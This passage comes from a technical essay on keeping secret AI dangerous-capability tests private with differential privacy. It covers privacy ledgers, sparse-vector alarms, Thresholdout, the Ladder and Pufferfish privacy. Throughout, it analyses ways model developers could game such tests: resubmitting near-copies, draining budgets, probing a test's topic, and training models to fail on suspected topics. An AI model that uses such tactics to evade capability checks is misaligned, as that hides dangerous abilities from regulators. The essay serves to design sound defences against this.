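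The parties must also base every choice of ε only on announced results. The test owner knows the items, so if the parties chose a larger ε whenever a model seemed likely to solve question 17, the choice itself would reveal information about that question.

### A separate account for each item

All of these rules count a privacy loss against every item for every submission, even items that had no effect on the score. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, instead track the loss for each record separately. On a test, an item that the model gets wrong adds nothing to the total, so the score would be the same if the item were blank, and no loss is counted against it. When an item's privacy budget is used up, the enclave leaves that item out and continues with the rest. *S-BDT* (2023), a method for training decision trees on private data, drops records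 in this way. The guarantee covers replacing a real question with a blank, and the loss from replacing one real question with another can be twice as large.

The balances have to stay secret because they depend on the marks. If the enclave disclosed after one submission that it had charged 24 of the 40 accounts, it would reveal the exact score. Disclosing which accounts it had charged would reveal every mark.

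This secrecy makes the method dangerous to use for an alarm. Suppose the accounts are large enough for ten submissions, and the model owner submits our model eleven times. By the eleventh, the accounts of the 24 items it gets right are all empty. The enclave drops those items and scores the model on the 16 it gets wrong, so it releases only noise around zero. Anyone who reads that score will conclude that the model is harmless, and the enclave can't report the problem without revealing the balances. The accounts of items that strong models can solve always run out first, and the alarm depends on those items.

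Per-item accounts work better when each release uses only a few items. A 40-item test is safer with one account that covers every item. The enclave can publish that account's balance because it depends only on the ε values the parties have agreed to spend.

### The ledger's rules

The ledger that records cumulative privacy loss needs a definition of a new submission. The safest definition counts any change to the weights, the surrounding software, the instructions or the settings. Only an exact repeat adds no privacy loss, because the enclave returns the stored score. The enclave should also record the loss before it releases anything, so that a crash or a power cut can't leave a released result unrecorded.

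Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a developer who wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Arena relies on this promise, but an enclave can publish the tested model's fingerprint, which lets an inspector with access to the released weights check that the models match.

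A result that only the test owner sees need not count against the model owner's privacy budget. But if the test owner then demands that the model be withdrawn, the demand reveals the verdict to the model owner, so the result should have been counted.

The ledger must also be kept after the enclave shuts down. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the parties shut the enclave down after the evaluation, and its host can switch it off at any time. A host who could restart it with an old copy of the ledger could use the same privacy budget twice. To prevent this, both owners could keep a signed copy of the latest balance, and the enclave could be programmed to run only if the two copies match. Trask and colleagues cite Meta's 27 versions as a reason for better testing, but their procedure has no rule for repeated submissions.

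Repeated submissions also let the developer choose which result to use. Singh and colleagues object that companies on Chatbot Arena could test many versions and publish only the best score. On a dangerous-capability test, the company would choose the lowest score. At ε = 1 for each release, our model has a 0.5% chance of not triggering the alarm on one attempt, but the chance that at least one of 27 near-identical copies doesn't trigger it is about 12%. If ten copies share a total of ε = 1, that chance rises to 98%. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently. The equivalent here is to keep an alarm in force, whatever near-copies score, until the developer can show that a later version is really different.

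### Owners who share results

If ten companies each have their own account of ε = 1 and pool their results, they can learn as much as one company with ε = 10. A test owner who can't rule this out has to put them all on one account of ε = 1, which leaves each with ε = 0.1 if they split it equally. Companies under the same government or with a common owner probably belong on the same account.

Separate privacy accounts can fail even without collusion. In *Big Bird*, Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a proposed web standard that lets advertisers measure whether their advertisements lead to sales. Each browser keeps a separate privacy budget for each advertiser. The researchers prove that one advertiser can learn more than its budget allows.

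Separate privacy guarantees for each company can fail for two reasons. The first is that new data can depend on results that others have received, as can happen with advertisers. A fixed test avoids this unless the test owner replaces items in response to one company's score and then tests another company on the new set. The second is a shared limit on top of the separate budgets. Whether the system refuses company B's request then depends on how much of its budget company A has used, which may depend on A's results, so B can learn something about those results from a refusal. Tholoniat and colleagues conclude that the firm guarantee has to cover everyone's results together.

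Companies may also submit at the same time. Regehr and colleagues report that running private computations in parallel loses no more privacy than running them in sequence under all the common definitions. *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters*, from 2023, covers filters in this setting. In practice, two enclaves could read the same remaining privacy budget and both use it, so each has to reserve the amount it needs before it starts.

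### Exhausting a test on purpose

When the privacy budget runs out, the enclave must refuse every further submission until the test owner supplies new items. A model owner can therefore easily avoid an alarm by submitting harmless models until the budget runs out, then releasing a dangerous one untested.

The parties can remove the incentive by agreeing that an untested model counts as dangerous. But under that rule, a test owner could keep a rival's products off the market by ordering needless tests or by being slow to write new items. The agreement would therefore need a deadline for a replacement test, and any tests the owner orders should draw on a separate reserve. Together, the two reserves must not exceed the total privacy budget.

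With a shared account, one company can also use up everyone's budget. Quotas limit the damage. If five companies share ε = 1 and each may use 0.2, a company that wastes its quota leaves 0.8 for the others. But quotas reduce accuracy, since even a single score released at ε = 0.2 has an average error of about five items. A company that can register new subsidiaries can also collect several quotas.

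Tholoniat and colleagues addressed the same attack in web browsers, where people register many websites to drain a browser's privacy budget. Their system sets quotas for sites that show advertisements and sites that sell things, and limits how many quotas a single user action can draw on. An attacker then needs real people to click and buy, and gains little from extra websites. For AI tests, the parties could tie each quota to something similarly hard to fake, such as a large training run that inspectors have verified. Small variations on one trained model would then share a quota, even if they were submitted under different company names.

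A limit on simultaneous tests would not be enough. Singh and colleagues suggest that Arena allow each developer about three unreleased versions at a time, which would be reasonable for a popularity ranking. But a company that replaced all three every week would make 156 submissions a year. On a secret test with total privacy loss limited to ε = 1, Gaussian noise would then need a standard deviation of about 47 items, even with exact privacy accounting.

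## Ways to release useful results at lower privacy cost

Under the accounting rules, every score uses up some of the privacy budget, but a regulator usually doesn't need the scores of models that are nowhere near the alarm line. If a company submits 27 versions and only the last is dangerous, the enclave can report "no alarm" for each of the first 26 and deduct from the privacy budget only once for all of them.

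### Charging only for alarms

The method is an algorithm called AboveThreshold, which *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) describes. Before the first submission, the enclave adds Laplace noise with scale 2/ε to the alarm line and keeps the result secret. For each submission, it adds fresh Laplace noise with scale 4/ε to the number of correct answers and compares this noisy count with the same noisy line. If the count is below the line, the enclave outputs "no alarm" and waits for the next submission. Otherwise, it outputs "alarm" and stops. The whole series uses ε of the privacy budget, however many submissions come before the alarm.

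The below-threshold results together use only ε/2 of the privacy budget because they are all compared with the same noisy threshold. Suppose someone replaces question 17. Each version's count then changes by at most 1, and so does the highest noisy count among the below-threshold submissions. If the noisy threshold also rose by 1, all of those submissions would stay below it. The threshold's noise has scale 2/ε, so a shift of 1 changes its likelihood by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The last submission must stay above the raised threshold, which requires a shift of at most 2 in its own noise. That noise has scale 4/ε, so reporting the above-threshold result uses the other ε/2.

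Repetition doesn't help the model owner much either. By submitting hundreds of copies, they could find out roughly how their score compares with the noisy line, but not how far that line is from 20. At ε = 1, someone who starts at even odds about a question can't get beyond 73% confidence, however many versions they submit.

AboveThreshold adds more noise than a single geometric release. At ε = 1, its two draws have a combined standard deviation of 6.3 items, compared with 1.4 for the single release. If the parties set the threshold at 19.5, halfway between scores of 24 and 15, AboveThreshold misses our model 20% of the time on its first submission. A single geometric release at ε = 1 misses it 0.5% of the time, but if ten releases share that budget, each misses it 32% of the time.

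The privacy guarantee stays the same however many submissions pass without an alarm, but accuracy falls because each harmless model is another chance of a false alarm. If a company submits ten models that each get 15 questions right, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. If each gets only 5 right, the chance is still 15%. Missing a dangerous model also becomes more likely. If nine models with 15 correct answers have passed without an alarm, the secret line is probably well above 19.5, and the chance of missing our model on the tenth submission rises from 20% to 31%. That is hardly better than releasing ten separate noisy scores.

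The textbook accuracy bound guarantees nothing useful on a 40-item test. *Clustering Algorithms for the Centralized and Local Models* (2017) states that, with probability at least 1 − β, every result over k submissions is correct to within (8/ε) ln(2k/β) items. For ten submissions, ε = 1 and β = 5%, that is 48 items, more than the whole test. The bound is pessimistic, but the exact figures above also show that error is a problem at this size.

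Exponential noise can avoid some of this loss. *Unbounded Differentially Private Quantile and Maximum Estimation* (2023) shows that AboveThreshold also works with this noise, which is never negative and has a lower variance than Laplace noise with the same scale. It reduces the combined standard deviation to 4.5 items. With the line raised to 22 to allow for the one-sided noise, the enclave misses our model about 12% of the time on a first submission, and a model with 15 correct answers sets off a false alarm equally often. Ten such models still produce a false alarm 68% of the time. The paper further improves the guarantee for monotonic queries, where a change to the data moves every count in the same direction. Test scores aren't monotonic, because a replacement question can raise one version's score and lower another's.

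AboveThreshold is best suited to long tests. Suppose the test has 400 items and an alarm line of 200, at ε = 1 and with the original Laplace noise. The enclave could then check a thousand models that each get 150 right, and the chance of any false alarm would be below 0.3%. Releasing a thousand separate scores instead would, under basic composition, require adding noise with a standard deviation of more than 1,400 items to each score. A company would therefore have little chance of exhausting a long test by submitting harmless models.

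After an alarm, the enclave can start again with a new secret line, but each run adds another ε of privacy loss, so the parties have to agree in advance how many alarms to allow. If they want a total of ε = 1 and allow two alarms, each run gets ε = 0.5 and has twice the noise of a single run at ε = 1. A regulator may also want to know how far above the line the model scored. *Continual Release of Densest Subgraphs* (2025) uses a version of the method by Lyu, Su and Li that releases a noisy estimate with the alarm, within the same total ε. The estimate uses part of that ε, which leaves less for the comparisons.

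Small changes to the sparse vector technique can remove its privacy guarantee. Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015), in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*, examined variants whose designers claimed that even alarms use no extra privacy budget. Researchers had already used these variants to choose features for machine learning and to generate synthetic data. Chen and Machanavajjhala found a subtle error in the earlier privacy proof and showed that the variants don't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε.

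Rivals may therefore want a computer-checked proof. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) provides one for a version of the technique in which the list of queries is fixed beforehand. This restriction matters only after the first alarm, even if the model owner designs each model version after seeing the last result. Until then, every result is "no alarm", so the owner could have written down the whole list in advance.

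### Reporting only clear changes

The Thresholdout algorithm applies the same idea to people who check their work against a hidden test set. It is meant to limit overfitting, which happens when someone adjusts a model to chance features of one set of questions, so that its score there no longer reflects how it would do on others. Revising a model in response to earlier scores breaks the usual statistical assumption that nobody saw results from the test set before choosing the model.

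Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, prove that differential privacy limits this kind of overfitting. If the released results depend only slightly on any one item, then so does any model that a developer builds from them, because further computation can't weaken the guarantee. A model that depends only slightly on each item can't be fitted closely to the whole set. In their theorem, if all the results together are ε-differentially private and the n items are a random sample, the chance that the model's share of correct answers on the test differs from its true ability by more than ε is at most

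6e^(−ε²n).

The theorem would also cover a model owner who uses the results to push the score down. If they learned about the items only from the noisy results, they couldn't build a model that does badly on this test and well on similar questions. With 40 items and ε = 0.1, though, the formula's upper limit on the probability of such a gap is 4, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Bringing the limit down to 5% takes about 480 items.

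Thresholdout uses an open set of questions, which the developer can use freely, and a hidden set. For each new model, the algorithm compares the scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the open score, which the developer already knows. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the hidden score with noise added, draws a new threshold and deducts one from a budget, which is otherwise left unchanged.

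Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data with 10,000 examples in each set and labels assigned by coin flip, so no classifier could truly beat 50%. A developer who picked 500 promising variables by checking them against an ordinary hidden set got a reported accuracy of over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was no longer inflated. The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, so it shows that the method can work in practice but doesn't test the formal guarantee.

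A test owner could use Thresholdout to catch a company that has trained its model to fail on published practice questions. Suppose our model gets 25% on a long practice set and 60% on the secret test, a gap of 14 of the 40 items. If the algorithm reports gaps of more than five items and the comparison uses ε = 1, it misses this gap 7% of the time. It also reports a gap 18% of the time for a model with identical scores on both sets. Releasing the noisy secret score would use more of the privacy budget. The experiment with 10,000 examples used a threshold of four percentage points, which on a 40-item test is 1.6 items, far less than the noise.

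The Ladder, an algorithm for contest leaderboards, uses only the hidden set. In Blum and Hardt's version (*The Ladder*, 2015), contestants see a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise they see their previous best again. The algorithm also rounds the new score to a multiple of the margin. When Blum and Hardt used their random-guessing attack on a leaderboard of 4,000 labels, scores on the ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated, while the Ladder's showed only a small bias. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's.

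A record of the highest score so far suits an alarm, because a company can't lower it by submitting weaker copies. But on a short test, a new score has to beat the record by a wide margin before the record is updated. Zheng estimates that a precision of 0.1 takes about 1,000 items and that the error grows with the cube root of the ratio of accounts to items. By that rule, a 40-item test needs a margin of about 29 percentage points, or 12 questions, and a company with ten accounts would raise this to 63 points. Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the margin automatically, but Zheng shows that a contestant can raise the recorded score by swapping two answers at a time.

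The original Ladder also adds no noise, so it isn't differentially private. Its first announcement is just a rounded score, which can reveal an item with certainty. The Ladder prevents overfitting by releasing little information. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) makes this argument precise. Ten pass-or-fail verdicts have only 1,024 possible outcomes, so a developer who follows a fixed strategy can end up with at most 1,024 different models, and any of them is unlikely to fit a long test closely by chance. But a single bit is enough to confirm that question 17 is in the test, so a leaderboard that "resists overfitting" may still reveal its items.

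### Feedback on several criteria

The Ladder's protection depends on records being rare. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) study tests that report several scores, such as one for each topic, and let readers weight them as they like. A version that is mediocre overall can then set a record for a reader who cares mostly about cyberattacks, and the next version can set one for a reader who cares about biology. Many more submissions set some kind of record, and the developer learns something about the hidden items from each one.

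For a fixed accuracy, the number of items needed in the worst case provably grows exponentially with the number of criteria. The growth stops when the requirement reaches the order of √k, where k is the number of submissions, because adding suitable noise to every answer is then enough. For any fixed number of criteria, the requirement grows only with the logarithm of k. Announcing only the name of the best model under each weighting doesn't avoid the problem.

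Allouah and Duchi also attacked stored results from four public benchmarks for language models. For each benchmark, they took two good models and created thousands of routers that randomly assigned each question to one of the two. They combined the routers that had received encouraging feedback into a single router by majority vote, then compared its scores on the reused questions with its scores on held-back questions.

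One version of the attack used a router's full set of topic scores, which were released unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every topic and better on one. The other used a single overall score, released only when it set a record. In each trial, the researchers measured the largest gap between the published best score and the best score on the held-back questions. The 90th percentile of this gap over 250 trials, averaged across the four benchmarks, was 8.4 percentage points with topic scores and 4.1 with a single score. The final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on the held-back ones in 95% of trials with topic scores and 49% with a single score.

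These attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the other three, with between 204 and 2,721 reused questions, or between 10 and 31 submissions per question. Ten submissions on our 40-item test would be 0.25 per question. In Blum and Hardt's analysis of exact scores, the bias from this kind of attack grows with the square root of that ratio, so the bias from ten submissions would probably be several times smaller than in the experiments and hard to distinguish from the sampling error of a 40-item test. A company that submitted 156 versions a year would make about four submissions per question, closer to the range that Allouah and Duchi tested.

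They leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem, and they cite a study of more than a hundred Kaggle contests that found little severe overfitting. But all of this concerns whether scores stay accurate. Two exact scores are enough to identify a suspected item, so having few submissions does not protect secrecy.

Allouah and Duchi's remedy, the Frontier Ladder, accepts a new set of topic scores only if it is clearly better than all earlier sets under some weighting of the topics. It makes this comparison with the same technique as AboveThreshold and adds Gaussian noise to the scores it accepts.

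To run alarms for several topics, the enclave can subtract each topic's alarm line from the model's score on that topic, then pass only the largest difference to AboveThreshold. Replacing one question changes the largest difference by at most 1, so four topic alarms use no more privacy budget than one. The announcement would reveal only that the model had crossed the line on some topic, and naming the topic would use more of the budget.

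### Drawing questions from a larger bank

A test owner with more than 40 questions has other options. Suppose they have a bank of 400, and for each submission the enclave secretly draws 40 at random and releases the score with geometric noise at ε = 1. A given question has only a one-in-ten chance of taking part. In the nine cases out of ten where it doesn't, replacing it changes nothing. In the tenth, it changes the likelihood of the result by a factor of at most e, or 2.72. The overall factor is at most 0.9 + 0.1 × 2.72, or 1.17, which corresponds to ε = 0.16. In general, drawing m questions from a bank of N gives

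ε_bank = ln(1 + (m/N)(e^ε − 1)).

This effect is called privacy amplification by subsampling. It works only if the model owner doesn't know which questions the enclave drew. If the owner learned that question 17 was among them, that question would again be protected only at ε = 1. The enclave must therefore make a fresh draw for each submission and keep it secret.

Scoring a random sample of 40 questions reduces the privacy loss from 1 to 0.16, but the enclave could get a more accurate score for the same privacy loss by running all 400. At ε = 0.16, geometric noise has a standard deviation of 8.9 items, or 2.2 percentage points on a test of 400. With a sample of 40, the noise has a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and random sampling introduces a further error with a standard deviation of 7.4 points. If a model can answer 240 of the 400 questions, its noisy score falls below 50% about 8%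 of the time with the sample and less than 0.1% of the time with the full test.

The benefit of sampling is that it takes a tenth of the computing. This matters little for multiple-choice questions but a great deal when each item is a simulated network that a model spends hours trying to break into, since running all 400 items for every version might be infeasible.

Sampling makes it harder to compare versions of a model, because each version gets different questions. If two versions get the same questions right, their scores on a fixed set differ only because of the added noise, and the difference has a standard deviation of 1.9 items at ε = 1. If each version gets its own random sample of 40 questions, the standard deviation is 4.6 items. A fixed set would therefore be better for a regulator who wants to know whether retraining has removed a dangerous ability.

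### Fresh questions for each submission

If the test owner writes 40 new questions for every submission and never reuses them, each question can affect only one score. After ten submissions at ε = 1, the total privacy loss for each question is therefore still ε = 1. Dwork and colleagues treat this as the conservative solution to overfitting, but the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of submissions. Ten submissions take 400 questions, Meta's 27 versions would have taken 1,080, and a company that submits three versions a week would need 6,240 a year.

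With 400 questions, the test owner can use them up in batches or reuse them with more noise. The table compares the options for ten submissions when no question's total privacy loss may exceed ε = 1. It assumes geometric noise, basic composition and a model with 60% ability. The last column combines noise with sampling error.

| Method | Questions written | Questions run per submission | Standard deviation of each score |
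|---|---|---|---|
| Same 40 every time | 40 | 40 | 36 points |
| Fresh 40 every time | 400 | 40 | 8.5 points |
| Random 40 from a bank of 400 | 400 | 40 | 9.1 points |
| All 400 every time | 400 | 400 | 4.3 points |

All three methods that use 400 questions are far better than repeating the same 40, so most of the improvement comes from writing more questions. Running the whole bank every time is the most accurate method if the test owner has enough compute. Fresh batches are slightly better than random draws, and the test owner can write each batch when it is needed instead of having all 400 questions ready at the start. Fresh batches also limit the damage from other leaks, because a stolen batch spoils only one result, not every later result as a stolen bank would.

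Writing that many questions may not be realistic. Someone has to invent each task and check that it can be solved and that the scoring works. For a test on weapons, that person needs both expertise and a security clearance. Some public benchmarks do regularly replace their questions. LiveBench, one of the four that Allouah and Duchi attacked, does this to limit contamination. But a test owner who is short of experts may reword old questions instead, and then the new batches protect privacy less than they seem to. If ten batches each contain a version of the same question about a laboratory step, the model owner gets ten clues about that step, so the privacy accounting should treat the ten versions as one item used ten times.

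New batches also vary in difficulty. If a model answers 60% of such questions correctly on average, the difference between its scores on two random batches of 40 has a standard deviation of 4.4 items before any noise is added. A score of 20 may therefore indicate danger on one batch but not on the next. Schools handle this by repeating some questions from one exam to the next and using them to adjust the scale. A test owner could do the same by replacing ten of the 40 questions each time, so that each question stays for four submissions. But each question would then affect four scores, and every score would have to use ε = 0.25 to keep the total privacy loss per question at 1. The chance of missing a model with a true score of 24 would rise from 0.5% to 16%.

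Replacing questions works well with AboveThreshold, because the test owner can keep using a set of questions until an alarm uses up its privacy budget. The owner would then have to write new questions after each alarm, including false ones. False alarms would be frequent on a 40-item test, so this too works better with a longer test.

### Different results for different recipients

The test owner already knows the questions, so the enclave could send the owner the exact score without using any of the privacy budget, as long as no one else saw the score.

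If the test owner uses the exact score to decide whether to demand the model's withdrawal, either decision reveals the verdict. Because the decision is based on an exact score, no noise protects the test questions.

Less formal actions can also reveal the verdict. The test owner might order a second test, ask for a meeting, warn an ally, or suddenly start protecting the kind of system the test was about. Any action that the model owner can see and whose cause they can guess belongs in the ledger as a privacy loss, though few test owners would think to record a phone call.

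The parties could agree that the enclave sends a noisy verdict to both sides and that the test owner will act only on that verdict, using the exact score only for work that leaves no visible trace, such as checking whether the questions are too easy. This agreement would be hard to keep when the verdict contradicts the exact score, which happens 27% of the time at ε = 1 for a model with exactly 20 correct answers. The test owner would then have proof that the model had crossed the threshold but would have promised not to act on it. A government that trusted its own test would probably break the promise, and a model owner who expected this would study the government's behaviour for hints about the exact score.

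Keeping the exact score from the test owner while the questions are in use would be safer. The enclave could seal the score until the questions are retired. If the questions are harmless to publish, everyone could then see the exact scores and check how accurate the noisy verdicts were. If the questions are hazardous, they must stay secret even after they are retired, and the scores would have to stay sealed or go to someone who has no say in what happens to the model.

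Other recipients may need less detail than the model owner. A regulator's public report, for example, could give a rougher figure. The enclave should produce it by adding more noise to the score it has already sent to the model owner. The model owner learns nothing new from this noisier score, so the total privacy loss stays at ε = 1, whereas a separate release computed from the true score at ε = 0.5 would raise it to 1.5.

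## What the guarantee does not protect

The privacy guarantee covers only the released score, not other information that leaves the enclave, such as error logs or a bill for computing time. Even for the score, it limits only what the model owner can learn about each individual item, and a rival may care more about the subject of the whole test than about the wording of any one question.

A government that writes ten questions about one make of industrial controller has probably found a weakness in it, or fears that someone else has. A rival who learned the test's subject could infer this without seeing any of the questions. They could also train their model to fail at every task involving that controller, perhaps without knowing the exact questions. *LeakScale* (2026), which measures how exposure to benchmark questions changes a model's scores, found effects that extended beyond the questions'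 exact wording.

### Finding the subject of a test

One submission can be enough to learn whether a test has questions on a particular topic. The model owner builds a version that answers questions about the controller and refuses everything else. If the test has ten such questions and the model can answer them all, its true score is 10, and at ε = 1 the announced score will almost certainly be between 7 and 13. If the test has no such questions, the announced score will be close to 0. An owner choosing between these two possibilities will be right more than 99% of the time.

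The privacy budget limits how many topics the owner can check. If the owner splits a total of ε = 1 evenly across four topics, each gets ε = 0.25, and the owner would be right about 86% of the time on each. The method also finds only questions that the model can answer.

Differential privacy does not hide the overall properties of a dataset. It is designed to let people learn them without exposing the individuals in the dataset, as Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020) point out in *Attribute Privacy*. A differentially private health survey can still show that smokers have more lung disease, and anyone who knows that a participant smokes can infer that this person is more likely to have it. The survey would have shown the same link without that participant.

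Leaving general properties of a dataset unprotected is often acceptable for personal data. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that inferring a general property of a training set poses no significant privacy risk, because the property doesn't concern any particular person. But a test owner's main secret may be a general property of the test. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) gives a closer example from business, in which a model trained on customer-service chats might reveal that a company mainly serves people with low incomes.

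No method can hide every overall property of a test, because the score is one of them. The test owner has to decide which other properties to protect.

### The bound for a group of items

Swapping one question can change the likelihood of a result by a factor of up to e^ε, so swapping k questions can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε). The last column of the table shows the effect if the enclave adds enough noise to protect all k questions together at ε = 1, which takes k times as much noise as protecting one question.

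| Items in the group | Factor at ε = 1 per item | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Chance of missing our model if the noise protects the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 31.8% |
| 40 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | practically 100% | 44.7% |

The version that answers only controller questions reaches the limit for ten items. If the test has ten controller questions, there is a 73% chance that the announced score is 10 or more, and any such score is about 22,000 times as likely as it would be if the test had no controller questions. A model owner who had thought there was only a 1% chance that the test covered this topic would then be 99.6% sure that it did.

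Any δ grows even faster with group size than the factor does. The standard bound for a group of k items is k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ, so at ε = 1 a δ of 10⁻⁵ becomes 0.81 for ten items, which guarantees almost nothing. An exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives a less pessimistic result. If an owner used the entire earlier budget of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for all submissions together on the controller version, they could tell ten questions from none 91% of the time.

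### Items that resemble one another

Each item is also less protected when other items are related to it. Kifer and Machanavajjhala made the general argument about databases. They showed, according to *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017), that differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on what can be inferred by an adversary who treats every record as independent of the rest. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an infectious disease. Someone who has it may have infected close relatives, so the relatives' records contain strong clues about that person even after a hospital deletes the person's own record.

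Test questions can be related in the same way. If a test owner uses one template to write ten versions of a task about breaking into a login page, a rival who suspects that one version is in the test can expect the others to be there too. The rival can then use evidence about all ten to judge whether that one is in the test. Questions by the same author can also be related, because a specialist in one laboratory technique will tend to write several questions about it.

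The link between questions doesn't have to be strong for a score to reveal more about one of them. Suppose each of nine related questions has a 60% chance of being in the test if question A is, and a 40% chance if A isn't. The model owner submits a version that answers only these ten questions. At ε = 1, an announced score of 10 or more is 14 times as likely if A is in the test, which raises a 50% belief that A is there to 94%, rather than the 73% limit for unrelated questions. Scores that high come up only about 5% of the time even when A is in the test, but a guarantee has to cover rare results too.

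The definition of differential privacy does not assume that records are independent, although critics have concluded that it does. Independence matters only when someone converts the factor e^ε into a limit on how much a release can change beliefs. A person deciding whether to join a survey can ignore this issue, because they control only their own record and want to know how much joining will add to their risk. But a test owner writes all 40 items and wants to know what the rival will believe, so the critics' objection applies in full.

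### Treating a topic as one item

The simplest fix is to redefine neighbouring tests as those that differ in all the questions on one topic. The guarantee then covers whole topics, but the noise grows with the size of the largest topic. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) describes the same approach for groups of related people and says the noise becomes unmanageable as the groups grow.

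On our test, protecting a topic of ten questions means missing the model 32% of the time. A longer test helps only if its topics stay small. Suppose a test has 400 questions and an alarm line of 200, and a model gets 240 right. The enclave would miss the model about 0.9% of the time if the test had forty topics of ten questions each, but 18% of the time if it had ten topics of forty. If the whole test is about one subject, this definition requires the result to be almost the same for any other test, so the alarm is little better than a coin toss.

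### Naming the secret instead

Kifer and Machanavajjhala proposed a more flexible definition, called Pufferfish privacy. The test owner lists the facts to hide, the pairs of facts that a rival must not be able to tell apart, and the beliefs the rival might hold beforehand. For every pair and every listed belief, the result may shift the rival's odds between the two facts by a factor of at most e^ε.

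Zhang and colleagues use this framework to define attribute privacy, which hides a property of the whole dataset. They distinguish two kinds. For a test owner, one would hide how many questions on this test are about biology, and the other would hide the share of biology questions the owner aims for whenever they write a test.

The amount of noise depends on how closely the score is linked to the secret. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) gives a general method for setting it. For each pair of secrets, the method calculates how far the scores would have to move to turn the distribution of scores under one secret into the distribution under the other. The noise is proportional to the largest such distance.

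Zhang and colleagues work through an example with four people and two yes-or-no attributes, which also applies to four questions that may or may not be about biology. If the model's chance of a correct answer is between 40% and 60% on either kind of question, Laplace noise with scale 1/ε is enough to hide how many are about biology, whereas group privacy would need a scale of 4/ε. The required scale rises to 2/ε if the chance can be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and to 4/ε, the same as for group privacy, if it can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

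A model owner who can submit any model can always create this last case, because the version that answers only biology questions has a 100% chance on one kind of question and 0% on the other. Another of Zhang and colleagues' methods adds less noise when the result already varies by chance, but the model owner can remove that variation too. Attribute privacy therefore reduces the noise needed for ordinary models but not for models built as probes.

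Pufferfish guarantees can also fail completely when the enclave releases a second result. Bai and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose the only listed secret is whether the test covers biology. The enclave prints two complete tests, always with the one that covers biology first. One is the real test, and the other is a fake drawn at random from tests of the opposite kind. A single printout reveals nothing about whether the real test covers biology, so it satisfies the definition with ε = 0. But a second printout contains the real test again with a new fake, so the reader can identify the real test because it appears in both.

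Bai and colleagues prove that Pufferfish guarantees add up reliably only if the method also satisfies inequalities like those of differential privacy. They recommend starting with a differentially private method and rescaling ε to allow for the links between records. An enclave could keep its ordinary privacy ledger and separately calculate how much protection each total gives a topic. That calculation still depends on the test owner's list of beliefs a rival might hold, and a rival with a spy in the test owner's office might hold beliefs that aren't on the list. The bound on replacing a single item holds whatever the rival knows.

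### Decoy items

A test owner could try to disguise the subject by adding decoy questions on topics they don't care about. The decoys have to count towards the score, because if the enclave ran them but left them out of the total, the controller version would still score 10.

Decoy questions that count toward the score can hide the test owner's priorities. If the test has ten questions on each of eight topics, the model owner can confirm that controllers are one of the eight but can't tell which topic prompted the test. But hiding one real topic this way takes 70 decoys, and they must require as much expertise as the real questions. Easy decoys would reveal the real topic, because a rival could build a version of the model that answers only hard questions on the suspected topic.

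Decoys also make the alarm less reliable. If the model has an independent 50% chance of getting each of 40 decoys right, the decoys add a random error to the total with a standard deviation of 3.2 items, more than twice that of geometric noise at ε = 1. The enclave could score the real questions separately, but that score would reveal what the decoys were meant to hide.

Removing questions takes less work. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* suggests a similar defence for training data, discarding examples until the mix resembles a publicly known one, but warns that the smaller dataset may produce a less useful model. If comparable public tests devote about a tenth of their questions to controllers, our test owner could cut its ten controller questions to three and keep the other 30. The mix would then look ordinary, but the test would have only three questions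 on the subject that worries its owner most.

### Publishing the topics

Truong and colleagues recommend publishing a test's design and keeping its content private. They cite the SAT, whose organisers publish detailed specifications but not the active questions. They also cite the face-recognition tests run by the US standards institute NIST, which publishes its protocols and often keeps the test data secret even after testing. If the topics are public, the score can't reveal them, and differential privacy protects what remains secret. The parties can also fix the number of questions on each topic, which is necessary for releasing separate topic scores.

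Broad topics are seldom worth hiding, since AI companies already publish assessments of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narrower subjects, such as the make of controller, may still be sensitive. The test owner could publish the broad topics and write no more than two questions on any narrow subject. At ε = 1, the ceiling for a pair is 88%. Lowering ε to 0.5 returns it to 73%, but means missing our model 5% of the time. This approach works only if the pairs are unrelated to each other.

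A model owner who knows the topics can train the model to fail on all of them. This would hurt the owner more than failing five known questions, because customers would notice a model that had become bad at computer security in general. Publishing the topics is probably the most practical response for a 40-item test, since it needs no extra noise for broad topics and no assumptions about the rival's beliefs. It does not help a government whose interest in a broad topic is secret.

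### Testing only deployed models

All of these probes rely on models built for the purpose. The parties could agree to admit only models that the company offers to customers, which would rule out a version that answers only controller questions. The restriction would also make attribute privacy more useful, because ordinary products are less likely to have a 100% chance on one topic and 0% on another.

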